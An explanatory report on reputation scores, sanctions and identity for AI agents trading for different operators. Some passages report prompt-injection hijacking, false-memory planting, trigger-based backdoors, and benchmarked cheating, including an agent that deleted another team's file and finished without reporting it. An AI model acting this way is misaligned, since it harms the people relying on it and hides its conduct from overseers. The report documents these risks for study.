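# Reputation systems and sanctioning among autonomous AI agents

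## How reputation and sanctions work among AI agents

Reputation systems and sanctions help keep strangers honest when they do business with one another. A reputation system collects evidence of how someone has behaved and shares it with others who are deciding whether to deal with them. A sanction penalizes someone because a court, a platform or a group of peers has found that they broke a rule. Medieval merchants relied on both, as online marketplaces do today. Researchers now propose using both for AI agents, which have begun to buy, sell and negotiate for different owners.

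An AI agent here is a language model with instructions, tools and memory that acts on its own towards a goal. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as working in a loop: the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change or replace it. The configuration is the model, instructions, tools and memory that determine how the agent behaves. An operator can quickly change any of these parts without changing the agent's name, and in *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) doubt that something so changeable can have a reputation at all.

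A dental clinic's purchasing agent might have to order 2,000 pairs of gloves by Friday from one of five seller agents, each with a different operator and none of which the clinic has dealt with before. The gloves may be thin, arrive late, or not arrive at all. Testing a sample from every seller would take too long, so the agent needs other buyers' experience. The clinic's staff can't vet every such purchase either. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade too fast for people to oversee them in real time, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. In one of their scenarios, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation and one pays the other to give way, an arrangement that depends on the payer keeping its promise.

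### Information, lost business and direct sanctions

Suppose that one of the sellers, Brightline, delivered late in six of its last twenty orders, and the clinic's agent reads this and buys elsewhere. The record helped the clinic choose, but it also penalized Brightline's operator, who lost a sale without anyone having to hold a hearing or agree on a punishment. Josang, Ismail and Boyd, in *A Survey of Trust and Reputation Systems for Online Service Provision*, call the incentive for good behaviour a "natural side effect" of reputation systems, and suggest "collaborative sanctioning systems" as another name for them.

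A direct sanction is a penalty that someone with power over Brightline, usually the marketplace, imposes on purpose after judging that it broke a rule. It is separate from lost business, though a low rating can lead to both. Hu and colleagues give the example of Uber, where a low rating may put passengers off a driver, who then loses business, and a rating below the company's threshold may get the driver removed from the platform. The removal is a direct sanction, even though a number triggered it.

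A platform can sanction an agent by cutting its score or reward, limiting its capabilities or limiting its participation. This classification comes from *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), which is about collusion, but the same sanctions can be used for most other misconduct. Where money changes hands, a marketplace can also make the operator pay fines or restitution, or forfeit a stake, which is a deposit the operator loses if the marketplace establishes misconduct.

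| Sanction | What it means for the glove seller | Human parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Score penalty | A lower score, and so fewer valuable orders | Points on a driving licence |
| Capability limit | Loss of a tool, such as private messages to other sellers | A restricted professional licence |
| Soft exclusion | Small orders only, under closer scrutiny | Probation |
| Suspension | No trading for a fixed period | Suspension of a licence |
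| Permanent debarment | No trading on this marketplace again | A lifetime ban from a profession |
| Fine | The operator pays the marketplace | A cartel fine |
| Forfeited stake | The operator loses its deposit | A builder's performance bond |
| Restitution | The operator makes good the clinic's loss | Compensation to a victim |

Sanctions in human institutions can be heavy. Idowu and colleagues cite the European Commission's 2016 fine of 2.93 billion euros against a group of truck makers and the World Bank's two-year debarment of the construction firm Colas Madagascar. Platforms can also impose stiffer penalties on repeat violators or when the evidence is stronger.

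### Deterrence and selection

A penalty deters when the judged party behaves better because of it. For example, after losing orders, Brightline's operator rewrites the agent's instructions so that it stops promising Friday deliveries it cannot make. Selection occurs when others avoid Brightline, whether or not it changes. Buyers end up with better gloves either way, but only deterrence improves Brightline's behavior.

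The difference between selection and deterrence matters more for software than for people. Selection works even on a program that doesn't respond to ratings, as long as its bad record stays attached to it. Deterrence requires the agent or its operator to respond. The agent can do so if its ratings reach its instructions or memory and change its choices, while an operator who watches the revenue can change the configuration. A fall in cheating across a market is therefore weak evidence of deterrence, since the cheating agents may just have lost their customers.

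*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, with sanctions that grow harsher as an agent's violations accumulate. In simulations of 500 rounds, selection by reputation left these sanctions entirely unused. The reputation system reduced the influence of misbehaving agents before they could accumulate enough violations to be sanctioned. This was partly due to the settings, which counted violations towards escalation only within a window of 50 rounds. The paper calls the case for sanctions as a safety net speculative. It also leaves open whether the existence of sanctions would deter an operator who had read the rules, which a simulation of this kind can hardly capture.

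### The reputation loop

Reputations form in a repeating cycle, as one order shows. Brightline ships the clinic's gloves, and the clinic's agent counts 1,900 pairs where it ordered 2,000. Brightline's system holds a log, a record of the agent's actions written as they happened, which includes the number of pairs packed. Someone then has to judge what went wrong. If the clinic's agent accuses Brightline of a short delivery, that accusation is a peer report. The marketplace may accept it as it stands or check it against the log, since the courier may have lost a box. The verdict goes into the reputation record, the store of ratings, verdicts and incidents under Brightline's identifier. The next buyer consults the record and decides whether to order, and each new order starts the cycle again.

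Hu and colleagues describe the same loop in more detail and list its assumptions. The identifier must keep referring to the same seller, outcomes must be traceable to that seller, its past conduct must predict its future conduct at least within limits, and a bad reputation must impose costs that change its behaviour or restrict its participation. Restricting participation is enough for selection, even if the seller itself doesn't change. But the restriction has to affect whoever controls the agent, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that on an open network the controller of a disgraced agent may abandon that agent's identity and start another at fairly low cost.

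The later steps go ahead even if an early one contains a mistake. If the courier lost the box but the marketplace blames Brightline, that verdict enters the record like any other, and buyers outside the dispute act on it.

### Indirect reciprocity

The clinic may never order from Brightline again, so direct reciprocity, in which each side repays the other, gives Brightline little reason to treat it well. In indirect reciprocity, third parties repay cooperation. One agent helps another, other agents learn of it, and one of them later helps the first agent because of it.

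The standard model of indirect reciprocity comes from Nowak and Sigmund (1998), *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Players meet in random pairs, one as a possible donor and the other as recipient. A donor who helps loses c, and the recipient gains a larger benefit b. Every player has a public score that rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse. In one simulation, 100 players started with a random mix of strategies, from helping everyone to helping no one, and players with higher payoffs left more offspring. Each player took part in 2.5 interactions per generation on average, so the chance of meeting the same partner twice was negligible. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone whose score was zero or higher.

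A simpler version of the model yields an exact condition. Scores are now just good or bad, depending on what the player did when last asked for help. Discriminators help unless they know that the recipient's score is bad, and defectors never help. If q is the chance that a discriminator knows the recipient's score, then discriminators can hold out against defectors only if

q > c/b.

Suppose purchasing agents from different clinics ask one another to check whether a seller's safety certificate is genuine. A check costs the agent that does it 1 cent and saves the agent that asked 5 cents, so the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b is 0.2. An agent that refuses saves 1 cent but has a bad score until another agent next asks it for help. In each round it is equally likely to ask or to be asked, so if play goes on indefinitely, it will need help once on average before it can restore its score. With probability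 q, the agent it asks knows about the refusal and turns it down, which costs it 5 cents. Refusing therefore loses money on average when 5q is greater than 1, that is, when more than one agent in five knows about the refusal.

Hu and colleagues present this inequality as both necessary and sufficient. In the original derivation, the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), because play may end before a bad score does any damage. For the certificate checks, this threshold is 1.5 rounds if everyone's score is known, about 2.3 if half are known, 9 if a quarter are, and 41 at q = 0.21. If q is below 0.2, no number of rounds is enough. Even when both conditions hold, discriminators must be common enough initially, since a handful of them among defectors will lose out.

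Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups. When Nowak and Sigmund let only about ten random onlookers see each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50, and 18% in groups of 100. A large open market of agents is much more like the last case than the first. The basic argument for a shared reputation record is that it can raise q, the probability of knowing another agent's reputation, for everyone, including agents that didn't see the transaction.

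The model carries over partly. It describes gifts, whereas Brightline is paid for its sales, but the temptation is similar. Skimping saves a little now, and the chance of discovery determines how often it leads to a lost order. The evolutionary part fits less well, because AI agents do not leave offspring in proportion to their earnings. The nearest equivalent is operators copying whichever configuration earns most.

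Simple scoring also has a flaw, because an agent that refuses to help a known cheat lowers its own score. Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, describe a remedy called standing, under which a player in good standing can refuse to help one in bad standing without losing its own good standing. They also report an analysis by the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa of all 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging and a rule for acting within this framework. Only eight, including standing but not simple scoring, were stable and led to cooperation.

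All of this assumes that the verdicts are right. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect of wrong verdicts. If μ is the share of verdicts that are reversed, good for bad or bad for good, two of the eight combinations remain stable only while b/c is greater than 1/(1 − 2μ). Helping must therefore be worth more than 1.25 times its cost if 10% of verdicts are reversed, and more than twice its cost if 25% are. The certificate checks, where the benefit is five times the cost, could remain stable with just under 40% of verdicts reversed. This wide margin depends on the strong assumption that every player knows every reputation and everyone agrees on them. Other errors also narrow it. If 10% of verdicts are reversed, one attempt to help in ten fails, and observers mistake one refusal in ten for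 help, the required ratio rises from 1.25 to about 1.54.

### Scores and error rates

A marketplace with thousands of sellers usually boils each reputation down to a reputation score, a number that it computes from ratings or verified events. A common choice is the Beta score:

score = (α + successes) / (α + β + all observations)

Every seller starts with α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures, and its score is the share of successes in the imaginary and real records combined. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) in effect sets α and β to 1, so a newcomer scores 0.5. Seven good deliveries and one bad one raise the score to (1 + 7)/(2 + 8), or 0.8. The imaginary observations make scores based on few deliveries less extreme. A seller with one good delivery and no bad ones scores only 0.67, while a seller with 90 good deliveries out of 100 scores 0.89. A marketplace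 that distrusts newcomers can raise β to lower their starting score.

The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is given the evidence. The score is the mean of that curve and doesn't reflect its width, so a seller with 799 good deliveries out of 998 also scores 0.8, on far more evidence than the seller with eight deliveries. Jøsang and Ismail also let ratings from buyers with poor reputations count for less and old ratings fade. A forgetting factor between 0 and 1 controls the fading, where 1 keeps every rating and 0 keeps only the latest. Without fading, the formula assumes that a seller's success rate stays constant, which may be wrong if its operator has replaced the model.

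A marketplace that punishes agents based on scores or reports needs to measure how often it punishes the right ones. The true positive rate is the share of violators it sanctions, and the false positive rate is the share of compliant agents it sanctions. When violators are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that many of the sanctioned agents are innocent. For example, if 10 of 100 sellers cheat, a marketplace that suspends everyone with a score below 0.7 might catch 8 of the cheats along with 9 of the 90 honest sellers. Its true positive rate would be 80% and its false positive rate 10%, but 9 of the 17 suspended sellers would have done nothing wrong.

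The sanction rates for violators and compliant agents usually move together. If the marketplace raises the bar to 0.8, it may catch the last two cheats, but it will probably suspend more honest sellers too. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) therefore tracks both rates as sanctions accumulate over 15 rounds of simulated interaction, and plots one against the other. A mechanism that sanctioned agents at random would have the same rate for both groups, so its curve would be a diagonal line. The further a mechanism's curve rises above that line, the better it distinguishes violators from compliant agents.

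### Reputation systems for agents in 2026

Most organisations do not yet need reputation systems or sanctions for AI agents. After consulting marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies mainly used agents for internal work that staff or software could check, or for narrow customer-facing tasks under strict guardrails. Systems that deliberately connect several agents were rare. When one organisation runs every agent, it can simply repair or remove a bad one. Reputation is useful when agents belong to different operators, whether on a shared platform with common rules or on the open internet without them. Consumer agents such as OpenClaw, which pursue open-ended requests with considerable freedom, already use companies' services.

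Reputation infrastructure for AI agents is taking shape around registries, which list agents and let others look them up. Hu and colleagues name NANDA, a registry and index for agents, and ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain. A marketplace can use such records to rank sellers, and a social platform for agents could use them to decide whose posts other agents see first. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a more specialised system for agents that write, review and audit software. It would keep a separate record for each kind of work, and a policy engine would use that record to decide, for example, how thoroughly to check a change before it enters a codebase. The paper leaves some problems open, including how to treat an agent that has no record yet.

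## What an AI agent's reputation is attached to

In a registry, Brightline is just a name. Behind the name are an operator, who collects the revenue, and a configuration, which includes a language model that probably came from another company. When gloves arrive late, the marketplace could record this against the name, the configuration, the model or the operator. The choice would hardly matter with a human shopkeeper, because the name, the habits and the person who loses money stay together, but with software any one of these can easily change without the others.

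Most of the new infrastructure attaches reputation to an agent's name. ERC-8004 ties an agent's identity to a blockchain wallet address, and Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can replace the software behind that address and keep the ratings. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which agents from different companies use to communicate, relies on providers' own descriptions of their agents and deliberately hides how each agent works internally. *AgentReputation* would keep an entry for each verified task, but the entry has no field for the model or instructions used, and the paper doesn't discuss what should happen to an agent's record when these change.

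### Four hard cases

The table sets out what happens to the record in four situations, depending on where the marketplace keeps it.

| Event | Name | Configuration | Model | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator swaps the model overnight | Score carries over to different software | Record starts again | The new model's record applies | Record continues |
| The operator makes a thousand copies | Depends on whether the copies share a name | One record fits all until their memories diverge | One record fits all | One record, with far more at risk |
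| The operator wipes the memory after a penalty | Penalty stays | Penalty vanishes if memory counts as part of the configuration | No effect | Penalty stays |
| An attacker hijacks the agent | Agent takes the blame | No change, so the weakness remains | Record reflects how easily the model gives in | Operator answers for its choice of model and tools |

Suppose Brightline, an AI seller, has completed 400 good orders when its operator switches it to a cheaper model. Buyers still see the same score, though the model that earned it has been replaced. Hu and colleagues call this config-swap laundering. It often happens without intent to deceive, since cloud providers update their models without notice. After the switch, the cheaper model's record with other sellers may be the best available evidence about Brightline's future orders. The operator's record still matters, because choosing models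 is part of running a seller well.

Copying mainly raises a problem of scale. A deposit that covers one seller's open orders won't cover those of a thousand sellers, and a defect that the copies share can reach a thousand clinics before any score changes. Strangers can also make copies. In what Hu and colleagues call fork laundering, an attacker reproduces a trusted agent's behaviour by sending it many queries, then modifies the replica and exploits the resemblance to gain trust. The replica has a different operator and no record of its own, so it fools only buyers who judge by resemblance.

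The memory wipe is a problem for keeping reputation records by configuration. Suppose the marketplace fines Brightline for a short count, and the agent stores a note to weigh every box before it ships. If the operator deletes the note, the agent goes back to packing as it did before the fine. But memory is part of the configuration, so on a strict reading the deletion has created a new seller that has never been fined.

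Hijacking usually works through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A supplier's web page might contain invisible text telling any agent to redirect its next shipment. If Brightline's agent obeys, the next buyer has good reason to care, because the agent will probably obey the next such page too. This is true even if blaming the agent seems harsh when its model and instructions haven't changed since yesterday. The risk depends on the model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety testing start-up, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The operator picks the model and decides what it may do unsupervised, so is best placed to prevent a repeat.

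None of the four bearers handles every case. The operator's record is the most useful for deciding whom to penalize, because the operator can change things. For predicting what the software will do on the next order, the configuration's record is more useful to a buyer, or the model's if the configuration's isn't available.

### Cheating rates by model

The model's name is the easiest of these to find out, and since December 2026 buyers have been able to look up how often some models cheat on ordinary tasks, using a benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Twenty models each work through 25 scenarios, and a model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that cheated when it had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB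 file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The models' cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%. A marketplace could use these rates to set a newcomer's starting score. With the Beta score, it could credit each newcomer with ten imaginary orders and count a share of them as failures, equal to its model's cheating rate. The last two columns below show the resulting scores at the start and after 20 real orders without a complaint.

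| Model | Cheating rate | Starting score | After 20 good orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 0.959 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 0.920 | 0.973 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | 0.859 | 0.953 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 0.491 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 0.372 | 0.791 |

For models at the extremes, the name is very useful to a buyer who knows nothing else, and it becomes less important as real orders accumulate. That would partly solve the problem of newcomers without a record. The name is much less useful for choosing between neighbouring models. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which almost reaches the estimate for Gemini 4 Neon.

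A model's exact version matters more than its developer. Cheating rates among Google's models in the table differ almost eightfold, and Anthropic's rate fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. CyberScoop reports that in separate tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers suspect training and alignment techniques instead. Good results on one trait also don't guarantee good results on another. The Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best but cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, well above the rates for the OpenAI models at the top of the cheating table.

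An average cheating rate can also hide differences between scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The difference would matter to a buyer whose task resembles the one bad scenario. The model is also only one part of an agent's configuration. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios in mid-2025 and found that cheating depended strongly on how the prompt was worded. Two sellers who use the same model with different instructions may therefore deserve quite different scores.

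### The argument against reputation for AI agents

Hu and colleagues conclude from problems like these that reputation is the wrong tool for governing AI agents. They argue that a reputation system has eight preconditions, and that four features of language-model agents violate them. They think holding the operator responsible works for now but will fail as agents delegate to other agents. They therefore want to constrain agents in advance instead of rating and punishing them afterwards.

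The four features are modular assemblage, persona fluidity, detachable memory and trivial fungibility. Modular assemblage means an agent's operator can change its parts one at a time. Persona fluidity means the agent's character can change with its prompt. Memory is detachable because the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, don't change while the agent works, so anything it learns from a penalty is stored separately, where someone can erase it. Agents are fungible because copying or discarding one costs almost nothing.

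| Precondition | What it requires | Features said to break it | What might still meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings concern the seller that buyers meet today | Modular assemblage, fungibility | A verified operator |
| Costly identity | A fresh start is expensive | Modular assemblage, fungibility | A deposit or a registration fee |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Persona fluidity, modular assemblage | A fixed configuration |
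| Iteration | The same seller keeps returning | Persona fluidity, modular assemblage | A verified operator |
| Observability | Outsiders see conduct or get reliable reports of it | Persona fluidity, modular assemblage | Buyers' reports and logs |
| Memory | Both the seller and the community retain the past | Detachable memory, fungibility | The marketplace's and the operator's records |
| Sanction sensitivity | Losing a reputation hurts | Detachable memory, fungibility | The operator's revenue |
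| Social learning | Others see the penalty and adjust | Detachable memory, fungibility | Other operators |

The eight preconditions are probably not all necessary. Sanction sensitivity and social learning are needed for deterrence but not for selection. Hu and colleagues' description of the reputation loop allows for selection, but their list of preconditions requires that exclusion hurt the agent. Yet they rely on the condition q > c/b from Nowak and Sigmund's model, in which defectors disappear because they earn less, not because they fear punishment.

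Hu and colleagues also trace all eight preconditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to duplicate. Companies have reputations without having bodies, but Hu and colleagues argue that a company's reputation ultimately rests on people, because shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. This is reasonable, but it also applies to Brightline as long as someone owns it, since the owner loses money when buyers leave.

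An AI agent's components can be replaced one by one, like the planks of the ship of Theseus, until none of the originals is left. One criticism of existing identifiers is that they identify the agent as a whole but not its components. This criticism is largely right, and it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's name alone. It is a weaker reason to give up on reputation, because a record tied to the agent's configuration would register a swapped component, and the operator is still there after the swap.

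As evidence of persona fluidity, Hu and colleagues cite a finding that giving a model a persona can make its output up to six times as toxic, and a proof that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, some prompt will trigger that behavior. From this and other evidence they infer that an agent's score is "systematically misleading", whereas a human's is merely noisy. But a prompt that makes an agent steal may never appear in an order for gloves. A score only has to predict conduct under ordinary conditions, and models clearly differ in ways it could predict, since one model cheated almost 80 times as often as another in the same 25 scenarios. Their argument about deception is harder to answer. They cite models trained to behave well in evaluation and to misbehave when a trigger appears. If Brightline's agent cheats only on orders above $10,000, no number of honest small orders will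 reveal it. Human sellers can do this too, but people find it harder to keep up an act.

The argument from detachable memory rests partly on a thought experiment about a virtual jail. If someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished, the agent may express regret and promise to reform, but the lesson is gone once the context resets. Hu and colleagues consider the four classic purposes of punishment and conclude that none can be achieved with an AI agent. Punishment can't deter it, because it carries no fear from one session to the next. It can't deserve to suffer if it can't suffer. Taking it out of service achieves nothing, because an identical copy can replace it within seconds. And they regard retraining it as engineering rather than moral growth.

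A marketplace does not need retribution or moral reform. If Brightline's operator fixes the packing routine, the clinic gets its 2,000 pairs. Removal works if the marketplace bars the operator or recognises the banned configuration when it returns. Deterrence can work through the operator, who keeps accounts and remembers the fine. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents themselves also react to a loss of reputation.

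Trivial fungibility threatens any record that a seller can abandon for free. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation function can both treat all identities symmetrically and withstand fake ones. A marketplace can avoid this result by treating identities differently, for example by counting only ratings from operators it has verified. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but they class this as economic regulation, not reputation.

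Hu and colleagues concede that RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language-model agents, succeeded because its agents had persistent identities and stable configurations and faced no adversaries. They write that this confirms reputation works when its preconditions hold. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can create those conditions in an open market, and Hu and colleagues think no one can. Much of the answer depends on how well a marketplace can establish each agent's configuration and operator.

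### Advance constraints and configuration binding

Hu and colleagues propose replacing reputation with "behavioural harnesses", which have three parts. Real-time monitoring compares an agent's actions with a declared specification. Automatic intervention restricts, quarantines or shuts down an agent that deviates. Configuration binding cryptographically links an agent's identity to the exact configuration that is running.

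Monitoring and intervention suit rules that a machine can check. A protocol can stop Brightline's agent from spending more than $500 or messaging rival sellers before any harm occurs. But it can't detect that the gloves tear, which clinics learn by wearing them or from other clinics that have. Advance constraints therefore replace only part of what reputation does. Configuration binding even assumes that agents have reputations, because in the version Hu and colleagues describe, any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation.

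To bind a record to a configuration, the marketplace could compute a fingerprint from the agent's components, a short code that changes if any component changes, and store ratings under it. Operators won't want to publish their prompts, so Hu and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that the approved configuration is running without revealing its contents. An operator that rents its model from a cloud provider would need the provider's help, since it can't check for itself whether the weights have changed.

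This restores continuity, because every rating under a fingerprint concerns the same software, but every change resets the score. With the Beta score, a Brightline that has delivered well in 90 of 100 orders has a score of 0.89, and correcting a spelling mistake in its instructions would return it to 0.5. If it fills 20 orders a week and its operator updates it weekly, its score can't rise above 0.95, even with a perfect record. If it changes after every five orders, the maximum is 0.86. Operators would have a reason to delay improvements, including security fixes.

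Bad sellers would have the opposite incentive. A seller with 14 late deliveries in 20 orders has a score of 0.32, so it would gain from a trivial edit that reset the score to 0.5. A marketplace could reduce both problems by carrying over part of the old record. If it halves the weight of Brightline's 100 orders, the score barely moves, from 0.89 to 0.88, but new evidence counts for more. Five failures in a row would then lower the score to 0.81, compared with 0.85 under the full record. The marketplace could also count failures in full and discount only the successes, though this would be hard on an operator that made the change to fix the fault.

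All of these schemes need a rule for how small a change counts as a new configuration, which Hu and colleagues call the granularity problem and leave open. Memory is the hardest component to handle. An agent that takes notes has a slightly different memory after every order, so if memory goes into the fingerprint, no configuration lasts beyond a single order. If it stays out, an attacker can plant false memories without changing the fingerprint. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate using only ordinary queries.

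The length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Cheating is so sensitive to wording that one new sentence in a prompt may matter more than a page of formatting rules. A better approach would be to rerun a fixed set of tests after each change and let the agent keep more of its record if its behaviour has shifted less. Each rerun costs money, though, and operators could tune their agents to the tests. Hu and colleagues expect a similar arms race over behavioural fingerprinting, which tries to recognise an agent from its conduct.

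### Operators, delegation chains and ownerless agents

Keeping the record with the operator avoids the granularity problem, since a company remains the same company when it edits a prompt. It also fits court decisions so far. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and lost. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim against a company selling AI screening software to proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employer's agent.

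Hu and colleagues accept that operators can be held responsible in the simplest case, where a known company runs an agent through a commercial service, but they expect this to fail as delegation chains grow. The person at the top would then become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for events they barely understood or controlled. Eventually there may be no person at the top, because agents can create other agents or keep running after their owners abandon them. Some agents already control their own blockchain wallets.

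Long chains of agents already exist. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a primary agent splits a request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, often from different companies, and argues that the emerging rules on liability still assume a single agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical case of where this could lead. A man lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap agents, which bring in an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI visits him because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, the other systems report that they followed their instructions, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

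A long chain is less of an obstacle for a marketplace than this story suggests. If Brightline's agent hires a courier's agent and the gloves disappear, the clinic can complain to Brightline, whose operator can then try to recover the loss from the courier. Building contractors answer for their subcontractors in much the same way, without understanding every trade. An operator will sometimes pay for a failure it could not have prevented, which is the unfairness the crumple zone describes. But this gives it a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully, and it knows far more about them than the clinic does.

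Ownerless agents are a more serious difficulty because no operator bears the loss. A marketplace can still refuse to admit them or demand a deposit from the agent's own wallet, and selection works on them as it does on any other seller. None of this affects an agent that can earn enough outside marketplaces to keep running. Hu and colleagues think the agentic web is moving towards long chains and ownerless agents. They may be right, but the operator is clear in the uses that Reid and colleagues found most common in mid-2026.

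Hu and colleagues draw a parallel with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Courts have long wavered between judging each personality separately, treating the personalities as symptoms, and holding the body responsible whichever one was in control. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that software, which has no body, will be harder still. But making the operator answer for whatever configuration it was running at the time would be a simple counterpart to holding the body responsible.

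### Agent identifiers and the algorithmic corporation

An operator can have a reputation only if others can find out who it is. Blycha and colleagues note that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and is technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Several proposals would fill this gap.

The most modest proposal is to give each agent a persistent identifier. Alan Chan and colleagues suggested one in 2024, similar to an aircraft's tail number, that would link to the agent's safety certificates, deployer and incident history. Hu and colleagues object that aircraft are physically stable and need new certification after modifications, while an agent's configuration can change silently. An identifier that leads to the deployer still helps penalize operators, even if it does little to help predict what the software will do.

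Blycha and colleagues want a public registry in which each agent is a legal object, tied to one or more identified people or companies. Digital contracts would state what the agent may do, software would check each action against them as it happens, and revoking the registration would end the agent's authority. The agent would not need to be a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a paper by Gervais and Nay also separates status, which is whether something counts as a legal person, from attribution, which is how the law assigns intent and responsibility. The law can attribute an agent's conduct to its developer, deployer or user without making the agent a legal person.

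Arbel and colleagues think that connecting an agent's actions to a responsible human, which they call thin identity, is not enough. They argue that thick identity, which separates agents from one another as actors with stable goals of their own, also matters because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews. In their view, the law could deter a competent agent from misbehaving by threatening to impede its goals, but only if the penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) compares a misbehaving agent to a rogue Walmart employee, whom the law holds liable directly instead of going after the shareholders. The comparison is incomplete, since Walmart itself often has to pay for harm its employees cause at work, which gives it a reason to supervise them.

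Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions on to other AIs. Anything done with the certificate would count as an act of the company, and anything done without it would have no legal effect on the company. This provides thin identity because each certified act can be traced to owners whose names are on record.

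Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. Whatever an AI's goals are, it needs money and computing power to pursue them, and these would belong to the A-corp. The manager would therefore share control only with AIs it trusted to have the same goals, and it would avoid breaking the law because damages would reduce the A-corp's resources. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money. Those that survived would behave like single agents with coherent goals, and liability could influence them as it influences ordinary firms.

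Thin identity requires no assumptions about what AIs want. Thick identity requires managers that pursue a goal consistently for long enough to protect the resources it needs, and their shifting personas and erasable memories give some reason to doubt that they will. Selection among A-corps requires less of the managers, but it takes time and many failures. Hu and colleagues welcome the proposal as a way to guarantee a responsible owner, but note that it restructures liability and does not make the agent itself accountable through its reputation. An A-corp's rating would also have the same weakness as a name, because the owners could replace the manager overnight.

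On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill based on a version of this idea, which would create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Each company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would hand AI a master key to the financial, economic and political system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that agents are entering these systems anyway, and that it is better if they do so under registered names and with assets that courts can seize. But they criticise the bill for leaving out the registry, the digital keys and the disclosure of owners, without which a victim may be unable to work out which company to sue. Disclosure would also matter to marketplaces, because without it an owner could let one A-corp go bankrupt and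 found another with a clean record.

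## Discarding a bad reputation and faking a good one

On an open network, the operator of an AI agent can discard a bad reputation by creating a new account, which takes almost no money or effort. Economists call this whitewashing. It is easier than replacing a bankrupt company with a new one, which requires filing paperwork. If an agent named Brightline has a long list of late deliveries, its operator can abandon the name and come back as Silverline, with no late deliveries on its record.

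Cheap accounts also make it easy to fake a good reputation. Silverline's operator can open 50 more accounts, pose as 50 satisfied clinics and give Silverline top ratings. Accounts that one party secretly controls in this way are called Sybil identities. Both abuses would be much harder if accounts were expensive or if each operator could have only one, but either measure would also burden honest operators.

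### Why newcomers pay for strangers' misconduct

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that much of the harm from whitewashing falls on honest newcomers. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats earn nothing. Everyone can look up the past actions recorded under any name. After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good, and new players take their places.

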